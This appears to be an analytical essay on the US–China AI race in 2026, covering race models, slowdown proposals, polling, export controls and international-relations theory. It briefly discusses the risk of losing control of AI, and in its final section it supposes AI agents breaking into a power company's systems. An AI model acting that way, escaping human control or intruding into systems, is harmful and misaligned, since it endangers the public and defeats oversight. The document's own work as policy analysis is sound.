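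In the race model, a leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is of the second team, whatever country that team is in. Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are American, so its large lead over Chinese developers does little to relieve the pressure to be less cautious.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the race as a contest for market share and investors' money. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". But Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader, which is a good reason to let someone else set the terms but does not reduce the danger.

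Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's call. They could be sincere and still keep racing, because a company that slows down alone mainly helps its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, repeats Anthropic's view that one company's pause "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much commercial competition adds to the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, three companies move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the computing power they used to make AI more capable, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. Removing the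 commercial prize first would close more than nine-tenths of the gap between the two risks. The prize accounts for less of the gap if Gan first makes each company take into account the harm its speed does to the others. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

These numbers depend heavily on their starting point. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the commercial contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average. Gan also left governments out, so the comparison covers only two commercial causes of haste and does not measure the effect of rivalry with China. It does show that companies could have reason to race dangerously without a foreign rival.

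National rivalry matters more as a reason for governments not to slow AI companies down. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explains that companies would have to agree on what counts as a slower pace and let someone check that they kept to it. The government would then have to remove legal obstacles to their cooperation, such as competition law, and bind any company that refused to join. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking for tools to make such a slowdown possible, but Trump was not interested and cited China as the reason.

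On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, they committed to safety controls and audits, but the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called in November for a law that would go further, with compulsory risk assessments, inspectors and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He rejected a complete stop because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also admitted that being ahead "accelerates the field", a drawback of his own strategy.

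Whether a slowdown would help China is less clear than either side suggests. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the United States can win by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. He writes that China already leads in open-weight models, and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Neither victory alone would make AI safer for Americans. *America First* suggests that foreign open-weight models progress partly because American ones do. If so, slowing the American companies together would also slow their foreign followers, and the American lead could survive, though the essay presents this as speculation.

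### The "triple risk" argument

Rendall and colleagues go further than Amodei and argue that neither country should race to superintelligence at all. They set out three risks:

- The country that starts the race could lose it.
- The race could cause a war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might misjudge the other's strength, and a country that expected to fall far behind might attack first. Governments might also let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time.
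- People could lose control of AI altogether. A race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes the two countries less willing to work on safety together.

Rendall and colleagues also respond to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. They reply that he assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to give up part of its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States, and that winning the race would increase this danger.

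Rendall and colleagues' central claim is that both countries would gain by not racing. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this up to a point. If two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions, disaster is certain, and both end up with nothing. If both promised complete safety and kept the promise, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1 − e/2, where e is the level of enmity, or 0.75 when e is 0.5. But if only one kept the promise, the other could cut its precautions very slightly, win for certain and expect almost 1. Because each side would have this incentive to cheat, inspections would matter more than good intentions. Rendall and colleagues accept that verification is a problem, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

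A country with a very large lead seems to have less reason to agree, because in the race model it can already take full safety precautions and still win. This holds only if the losing team can do no harm afterwards. If a careless Chinese project could still cause a disaster, Americans would benefit from Chinese caution however far ahead the United States was. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods may be harder to share, because a method that makes a system follow instructions reliably can also make it a better weapon.

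If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, an American slowdown would be less damaging than Trump fears. But China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China could change its position once its companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Even a full agreement between them would leave out many other countries, since a 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries.

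## How voters and critics respond to the race argument

Trump cited China as his reason for refusing an AI slowdown, but according to securitization theory, a warning about a threat succeeds only if its audience accepts it. In polls since 2025, most Americans have said they want their country to lead in AI but would not give up safety rules to do so. The size of that majority depends much on who asked and how.

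### Safety rules or speed

Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of adults in a Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with SCSP, which wants the United States to protect its lead in AI, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to seek this result.

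But Gallup presented slower development as the tradeoff, while other pollsters have mentioned China. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that would manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, limited regulation or strict regulation "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader", and the lead for regulation shrank to ten points.

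America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling group, told poll respondents that slowing American AI could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader. It then asked whether rapid AI development at home or Chinese leadership was the greater risk to Americans' safety, and more people chose Chinese leadership. In its advice on how to use the result, the group wrote that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions", though it conceded that rapid development was still a minority position.

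| Price of caution named in the question | Chose caution | Chose speed or leadership | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Less chance of staying ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | – |
| Countries like China might lead | 43% | 33% | 23% |
| The Chinese Communist Party could lead | 36% | 43% | 22% |

The pollsters used different samples in different years, so the wording cannot fully explain these differences. A majority can also still support regulation when a question names China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a survey by the same company a year earlier, most voters had also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down, which is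 compatible with putting stricter rules first.

Trump's voters are divided. *Poll* (2026), a news report on Republican opinion, describes supporters of his MAGA movement as split 42 to 42 between making AI safe and beating China with fewer safeguards. Among his other voters, 54 per cent put safety first, even if that let China develop AI faster.

### How much people care about leading

RAND, a research institute, surveyed 2,000 Americans in the spring of 2025 and asked whether the public saw AI as a contest the country must win. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports "a resounding yes", because 72 per cent rated American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, though 6 is only one step above the middle. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) suggests much weaker support. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed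 that June, 43 per cent called leadership extremely or very important.

Another 34 per cent of Pew's respondents called leadership somewhat important, which brings Pew's total to 77 per cent, close to the 79 per cent of Gallup's respondents who called it important. About three-quarters of Americans care about leading, and perhaps four in ten care a great deal. Those who care a great deal are more likely to be older and Republican. Pew found that 56 per cent of people aged 65 or over rated leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

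Many people also misjudge the state of the race. The United States was ahead on tests of model capability, but only 12 per cent of people told Pew that it was more advanced than China, while 36 per cent said the reverse and a third were not sure. Seven months earlier, 48 per cent of registered voters in TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) had said that the United States was leading "the race" and 25 per cent that China was. TechNet surveyed a different group and did not offer a tie as an answer, but the large gap between the two polls suggests that many people hold no firm view. A politician can probably tell them that the country is winning or losing without meeting much resistance.

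### Who pays for the poll

TechNet, an association of technology companies, wants one national AI policy. In November 2025, as Congress considered blocking state AI laws, TechNet asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between a single national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own". They chose the national policy by 71 per cent to 29, with no option to be unsure. They had already answered questions about whether China could be winning and whether other countries were moving faster. After more questions about China, start-ups and security, TechNet asked again, and support rose to 75 per cent.

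That same week Demand Progress, a progressive group that opposes preemption, polled 2,257 likely voters. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 52 per cent wanted states to be free to make AI laws and 35 per cent did not. Respondents also preferred a national minimum that states could exceed to a single standard that they could not, by 53 per cent to 34. Both polls can be right, because people may dislike the idea of fifty separate policies and still want their own state to be able to add protections.

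Demand Progress also polled voters on the national security argument. Republicans wanted to use the annual military funding bill to block state AI laws because, they said, progress in AI was essential to national security. Democrats called this an unrelated and unpopular addition to the bill. Voters sided with the Democrats by 48% to 30%, but the question named the parties, and many respondents seem to have followed their own party. The conservative Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* mentioned neither the parties nor the security argument, and its respondents opposed using a military spending bill this way by 57% to 19%.

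Supporters of regulation also word poll questions in ways that favour their side. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) surveyed about 750 Republican voters on how the government should treat risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41 per cent chose government approval before release, and 9 per cent chose neither. The poll did not offer voluntary testing as an option. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) did offer it to 1,007 likely voters in June, and 65 per cent chose required review while 22 per cent chose voluntary testing. The institute favours safety rules and recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels, but its findings deserve more trust than a result from a single question because it tried eight wordings, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

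### What the 76 per cent were asked

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic let pollsters ask about a real exceptional measure, forcing a company to supply its AI. In a March opinion article, Sharma (2026) wrote that 76 per cent of Americans opposed letting the government force AI companies to provide unrestricted access for surveillance. The figure comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March, but the question was different. Pollsters told respondents that "some experts warn" of unprecedented government surveillance through AI and asked how concerned they were. Forty-seven per cent said they were very concerned and 29 per cent somewhat concerned. The group's own announcement, *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026), describes the result correctly.

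It is easier to express concern about something experts warn of than to oppose a particular government power. The closest question in the poll asked what the government should do if a company refused to let it use AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons:

- 41 per cent wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards.
- 12 per cent wanted it to require the company to allow those uses.
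- 16 per cent wanted it to ban the company from doing business in the country.
- 31 per cent were not sure.

Data for Progress (2026) did ask about compulsion, in a survey of 1,251 likely voters over the same three days. One question included both the department's reason, that it needed AI to keep a military advantage over countries like China and Russia, and the companies' objection to weapons that kill without human approval. Thirty-nine per cent agreed that the government should be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations, and 53 per cent disagreed. When the purpose was analysing citizens' personal data to find security threats, 29 per cent agreed and 66 per cent disagreed. Republicans supported compulsion for military use by 55 to 36 per cent but opposed it for personal data by 52 to 40 per cent.

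Demand Progress also commissioned this survey, but a sponsor with different views got a similar answer. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of adults opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply and 35 per cent supported it. A sizeable minority accept compulsion because of competition with China, but fewer do when the measure would reach their own phone records.

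### Experiments with the China message

Comparing polls cannot isolate the effect of mentioning China, because their samples and questions differ. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested that effect with an experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019. They showed a message to people chosen at random and compared their answers with everyone else's.

All the American respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article urging the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead of China. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. Everyone then rated two statements, one supporting more military AI spending and one supporting cooperation with China.

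The call to stay ahead barely changed either rating. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military spending by 27 per cent. But the comparison group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of an added call to compete, not the effect of describing AI as a race. The survey also took place years before DeepSeek released R1, and Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about regulation or privacy.

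Good experiments that test a China message on those two subjects are much harder to find. Other messages can change opinion on regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American respondents a positive account of AI's effect on the environment, which lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A well-written message about China might do the same, but the TechNet poll can't show whether it would, because everyone in it heard about China.

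### Opinion in China

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries on how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. The Chinese public does not appear to want an unregulated AI race.

Chinese students are also optimistic. In the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, 80 per cent of students expected AI to do more good than harm, and about 61 per cent thought that safe AI would require cooperation between China and the United States. The survey also reports strong support for government regulation, but 31 per cent were in favour and 6 per cent against, so most students took neither side.

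These results provide little evidence about the race argument. Students at elite universities are not typical of the country, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise government policy in a survey. Chinese respondents who agree that AI requires regulation may have the existing rules in mind, including censorship. Neither survey's published findings show whether people would accept weaker protection to overtake the United States.

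### Accusations against critics

Most voters already preferred safety rules, which gave opponents of those rules a reason to discredit the warnings behind them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026, the day after his remarks in Ireland, Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage the country. He accused Democrats of stoking panic and argued that a slowdown would waste the country's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks had already spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a "psyop", or psychological manipulation campaign, connected with the election and the growing threat from open-source AI.

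Anyone can test the claim that a slowdown would help China without knowing why a critic spoke up. Accusing the critics of secretly coordinating requires evidence such as payments or messages, and Basu quotes no such evidence from Trump or Sacks. The people the two men accused were mostly American officials and politicians. Even proof that wealthy Americans had paid for the warnings would not make the critics agents of China.

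Trump had reason to ask why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. They may be frightened by what they have built. They may also expect the rules to hurt smaller companies and open-weight developers more than their own, a commercial motive unrelated to China.

The Chinese government has not acted as if the warnings helped China. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and its minister of state security issued a warning of his own. The headline of Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) lists both China and Europe among the worried. Chinese leaders might still be pleased if only the United States slowed down.

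Foreign governments and their supporters do sometimes interfere in American disputes, and investigators can document it. In 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that fake pro-China accounts had posed as concerned Texans to oppose a planned plant for processing rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. Mandiant had examined the accounts and linked them to a network it already knew. The posts attracted little attention. Although the case concerned metals rather than AI, it illustrates the kind of evidence that an accusation of foreign influence needs. Such evidence would not settle a local dispute, because a plant can pollute a river even if some of the accounts warning about it are fake.

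Critics of the race argument also question the motives of its promoters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article accepts that some promoters are sincere, but says others want contracts or looser rules. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accuses the government and technology companies of using fear of China to win over Americans who object to new data centres.

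### Data centres and the people who live beside them

The race argument for data centres has four steps:

1. The United States leads in AI partly because it has more computing power than China.
2. More computing power requires more data centres and more electricity.
3. If communities refuse them, American companies will build too little and China will catch up.
4. Residents should therefore accept them.

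The first two steps are plausible. The third depends on how many places refuse data centres. A company that one county turns away can apply to the next, so a single refusal does the country little harm, though widespread refusals could do more. Supporters of the race argument have reason to worry about this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, while 21 per cent supported them. AsiaOne describes politicians of both parties distancing themselves from the projects while Trump continued to back them.

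The fourth step does not follow from the others, because a national need for data centres does not determine who should pay for their side effects. If a hypothetical data centre added $15 a month to the electricity bills of 20,000 households, the total would be $3.6 million a year. A company spending $1 billion on the site could reimburse those households in full each year for about 0.36% of that amount. Money cannot refill a well or restore farmland, but where a payment would solve the problem, competition with China is no reason to leave local residents to pay.

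Many opponents of data centres seem willing to accept them if they come with protections. When the AI Policy Institute offered likely voters a choice between local data centres with no AI-specific rules and no data centres at all, 57 per cent chose none. When the data centres came with safety standards, transparency rules and job protections, the share choosing none fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent accepted the data centres. Those protections did not cover water or electricity prices. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that the most appealing approach to building more data centres was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage.

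Governor Shapiro's order in Pennsylvania, with its binding commitments on energy prices, is close to what these voters say they want. The order may slow some projects or send them to other states. If companies keep building there anyway, it will be harder to argue that residents must bear the costs for the country to lead in AI.

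## How foreign-relations theories explain the same competition

Most theories of foreign relations start from states and address why the United States and China compete at all. They seldom cover privacy laws, chatbots or the people who live near data centres, but each has implications for life at home. Some scholars have tried specifically to explain how a foreign rivalry changes a country internally.

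### Realism and the security dilemma

Realists argue that states compete because no higher authority keeps the peace among them. The US government can estimate how much computing power China has, but it cannot know what Chinese leaders will want in ten years, so it prepares for the worst. Kenneth Waltz set out this reasoning in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that great powers try to dominate because they see dominance as the surest protection. Realists explain the AI rivalry in the same way, since AI may add to military and economic strength and neither country wants to leave it to the other.

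The competition can become dangerous even if both sides only want to be safe. In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

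AI largely meets the second condition, because a foreign intelligence service cannot tell whether the owner of a flaw-finding model means to repair software or attack it. Whether AI meets the first condition is less certain. An attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix them all, but the defender can search its own code first.

A realist would expect both governments to guard their research, hunt for spies and press companies into serving national security. Much of what American officials did in 2026 fits, including the classified test of models' hacking ability. But realism doesn't explain why the same rivalry led Trump to go easy on AI companies and Chen Yixin to call for tighter control. Waltz did not mean his theory to explain particular policies. Later realists added leaders' perceptions and the structure of the state as steps between foreign pressure and policy. Their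 version fits better, but it relies on domestic factors for much of the explanation.

### Power through widespread use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies such as electricity change the balance of power slowly:

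1. A general-purpose technology does little for the economy until many industries reorganise their work around it, which can take decades.
2. Those industries need large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it, more than they need a few brilliant inventors.
3. The country that trains such engineers becomes more productive across its whole economy.
4. Years of faster growth then give it more power than its rivals.

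Ding tested this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry and was ahead of the United States in much of science. The United States still overtook the other powers economically because it trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through many industries. In the 1980s, Japanese companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and Japan never caught up. In a 2023 article, Ding found that China ranked far lower on spreading technology than on inventing it. The State Council's "AI Plus" targets suggest Chinese leaders want to change that.

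If Ding is right, a few months' delay to a frontier model matters little, and the race argument against safety tests loses most of its force. Rules that affect ordinary users matter more. A privacy law could slow adoption by making it harder for hospitals to buy AI systems, or speed it up by increasing trust. Secrecy also looks more harmful when it keeps people from using a finished model, as the shutdown of Fable 5 did.

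But Ding's theory draws on only three industrial revolutions, and none of the earlier technologies helped to invent its own successor. If AI systems increasingly do the research that improves them, a short lead at the frontier could grow before the slower process Ding describes takes effect. His theory also concerns long-run economic power, so it is less useful for understanding a sudden military advantage.

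### Several contests at once

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND divide the competition into five contests. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, argue that the United States has a narrow lead in only one of them, and give each a different domestic agenda:

- **Innovation.** American companies are slightly ahead in the pursuit of AGI. The government should help them get computing power, data and energy, and protect their research from spies.
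- **Military and intelligence use.** American agencies buy slowly and lack early access to new models, while the Chinese state can turn commercial technology into weapons more easily.
- **Use in the economy.** China installs more industrial robots than any other country. The United States should subsidise AI in factories, retrain workers and strengthen unemployment benefits.
- **The world's AI infrastructure.** Countries that build on Chinese chips, data centres and standards may import surveillance and censorship with them.
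- **The race to the bottom.** Both countries may cut corners on safety, and both should try not to.

This framing is more useful than that of a single race because it separates policies that politicians often lump together, such as loosening rules on hiring tools and speeding up frontier research. But Kahl and Mitre treat domestic policy mainly as a means of winning. They want help for displaced workers partly because mass unemployment could destabilise the country, and their summary does not list privacy separately as something Americans might value for its own sake.

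Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reaches a similar conclusion about China. His *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026) describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, and less on raw computing power. Chan attributes this to both constraints on the industry and government policy. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company that cannot buy enough chips has good reason to present efficiency as its strategy.

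A month later, Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts about a race to reach it. Chinese companies may still want AGI.

### Chinese official thinking in 2026

In public, Chinese leaders say governments should control AI together. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Four days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported.

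A realist would suspect self-interest behind China's 2025 proposals for global AI governance. The country that is behind gains most from rules that slow the leader, and China has more allies at the United Nations than it would in a negotiation in Washington. In *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu interprets the proposals as an attempt to win acceptance abroad for China's state-led approach. She thinks both governments want control, legitimacy and influence, though only the Americans speak openly of supremacy.

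In a September article, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned of hostile forces and called for new laws on AI research, development and use, and for fuller enforcement of the laws on cybersecurity and espionage. In a passage that Hengesbaugh translates in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Chen asks for protection of data and privacy rights and, a few lines later, for punishment of people who use AI to spread "harmful information". The same laws could therefore protect people in China from a careless company and expose them to the police.

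Hengesbaugh, an American lawyer, argues that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to restrain AI, because an agent that hacked a ministry or produced forbidden content would threaten the party's authority. Chinese developers have good reason to worry about that, but a developer who fears embarrassing the party may put more work into political filters than into preventing an accident that harms the public.

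The history of the Chinese state explains some of this without reference to a race. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) starts with Deng Xiaoping's decision after 1978 to base national recovery on science. Living standards then rose so fast that many Chinese people came to associate technology with progress, while the party kept its controls on the media and independent organisations. Bequelin argues that talk of an AI race obscures this history, though he also says American pressure now helps shape Chinese policy.

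Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese leaders as newly confident after DeepSeek released R1. A confident government may regulate more strictly because it worries less about slowing its companies, or it may compete harder because it believes it can reach the frontier.

### How foreign pressure enters domestic politics

Waltz had earlier sorted explanations of war into three "images": human nature, the internal make-up of states, and the international system. Scholars using the second image explained foreign policy by domestic causes. In *The second image reversed* (1978), Gourevitch examined how the international system shapes domestic politics. He grouped earlier answers into those that stress the world economy and those that stress war and military rivalry. In the second group, the historian Otto Hintze argued that Prussia, surrounded by rivals, built a large army and an authoritarian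 state to support it, while Britain, protected by the sea, could rely on a navy and have a strong parliament.

Gourevitch thought that a country's response to foreign pressure depends on which groups at home have the power to choose it. In the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap foreign grain to Europe, which put much the same pressure on Germany and Britain. German landowners allied with heavy industry and obtained tariffs in 1879. British manufacturers and workers wanted cheap bread, and Britain kept free trade.

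The AI rivalry has produced different responses too. In the United States it helped a coalition of AI companies, data-centre builders and politicians who distrust China to press for lighter rules. State legislators, parents' groups and residents resisted, and the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium. The coalition is unstable because Nvidia wants to sell China chips that many of the same politicians want to withhold. Gourevitch's approach involves asking who gains from each response, a question that theories that treat each state as a single actor leave out. It does not predict who will win these disputes.

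### The garrison state

In "The Garrison State" (January 1941), Harold Lasswell imagined a world in which "specialists on violence", such as soldiers and police, replaced business people as the most powerful group. Bombing had made every civilian a possible target, so whole populations would share a constant sense of danger. Rulers would use that fear to direct industry, manage public opinion and suppress dissent, while elections and parliaments lost their purpose. Lasswell presented this as a possibility to watch for and prevent.

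Some American policies of 2026 resemble the early signs he described. The NSA's role in reviewing models, the secrecy of the review framework and the Defense Department's action against Anthropic all gave security officials more influence over a civilian industry. Officials had cited foreign threats as the reason for most of these measures.

Other evidence counts against Lasswell. Anthropic could sue the government and win in one of two courts, and state governors could still set terms for data centres. The armed forces also depend on private companies for their best AI, which gives those companies some power of their own. Aaron Friedberg argued in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that the Cold War did not turn the United States into a garrison state because Americans distrusted central power and had institutions that expressed this distrust. As a result, Washington bought weapons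 from private firms and limited taxes and conscription. These limits offer real but incomplete protection, because an agency can buy surveillance from a contractor without conscripts or much money.

### When rivalry widened rights

Competition with a foreign power can also expand freedom at home. Mary Dudziak gives the best-known example in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000). After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union competed for influence in Asia and Africa, and Soviet newspapers eagerly reported American lynchings and segregation. American diplomats warned Washington that the country was losing friends because of it. In December 1952 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Its brief quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson on the damage that racial discrimination did to foreign relations. When the Court ruled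 against segregation in 1954, the government's Voice of America radio quickly broadcast the news abroad.

In Dudziak's account, campaigners for Black Americans' rights had organised, sued and risked their lives, and the rivalry with the Soviet Union gave officials another reason to listen to them. The rivalry also limited which demands officials would consider. The State Department took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport because he criticised American racism when he was abroad, and officials preferred demands for legal equality to demands for economic change.

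A similar process has already affected surveillance, although the pressure came from allies. Max Schrems won his cases against the two EU–US data agreements partly because American intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data too easily. President Biden responded in October 2022 with an order that limited foreign surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and gave Europeans a way to complain. American companies wanted to keep transferring data from Europe, so the government had a commercial reason to protect privacy.

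Competition with China could work like this if other countries chose AI suppliers partly for how they treat people's data. But database searches are harder for foreign newspapers to show their readers than segregated schools, which can be photographed. China is also in a weak position to criticize other countries for surveillance. It may find it more effective to criticize American carelessness about AI safety, and Xi's language about human control suggests that he sees this opportunity.

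### Chip export controls

The export controls on AI chips, in force since 2022, are a common test for these theories. Officials tightened them in 2023 to stop sales of Nvidia's H800. Biden and Trump disagreed about most AI policy but both kept controls in place, as a realist would expect.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Earlier rules covered shipments but not remote access, so a Chinese company could use American chips in a Malaysian data centre (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre serving companies based in China or certain other countries if its computing power exceeds 12 million units (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Computing power here is a chip's speed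 multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s.

Epoch AI's estimates of training computation imply that 760 such chips, running at 40 per cent of top speed, would take more than 50 years to train Grok 4 and about a year and a half to train Qwen3-Max. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but hardly any frontier training. Companies now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although firms based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

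China's response fits the security dilemma. Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell it the H200, a less advanced chip, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese orders were scarce because the country was building its own chips. He thought China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese government had also hesitated to let companies import H200s, giving DeepSeek, Alibaba and others only conditional approval, Egypt Independent reports. A buyer who fears losing a supplier has good reason to look for another, even if switching has drawbacks. The controls may therefore slow China now but, by encouraging it to make its own chips, become less effective later.

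Realism is less helpful in explaining the details of the November rule. Disputes between departments, and between two views of China, affected when the rule appeared and what it contained. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen that happen. Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing.

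In "How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War" (2025), Anu Bradford, Eileen Li and Matthew Waxman argue that the measures a government uses in this contest depend on which ones its own political system allows. For example, a 2018 law let the Commerce Department issue the chip rule without first asking for public comments, as Johnson (2026) points out in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. But Trump needed Congress to override state AI laws, and he still had no statute by the end of that month. He cited the same rival in both cases, but the law gave him far more power over exports than over states such as California.

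Export controls also affect people at home. Data centres have to identify their customers, so they collect and keep more information about them. The June letter on Fable 5, issued under the same branch of law, cut off access for Americans too.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI within their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government's announcement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in *U.S.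 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

The security dilemma explains why rivals would want such a channel. If AI agents like those in the OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an American attack. A quick warning could prevent a reprisal, and neither side would lose power by giving it. Kahl and Mitre had recommended starting cooperation by sharing this kind of information.

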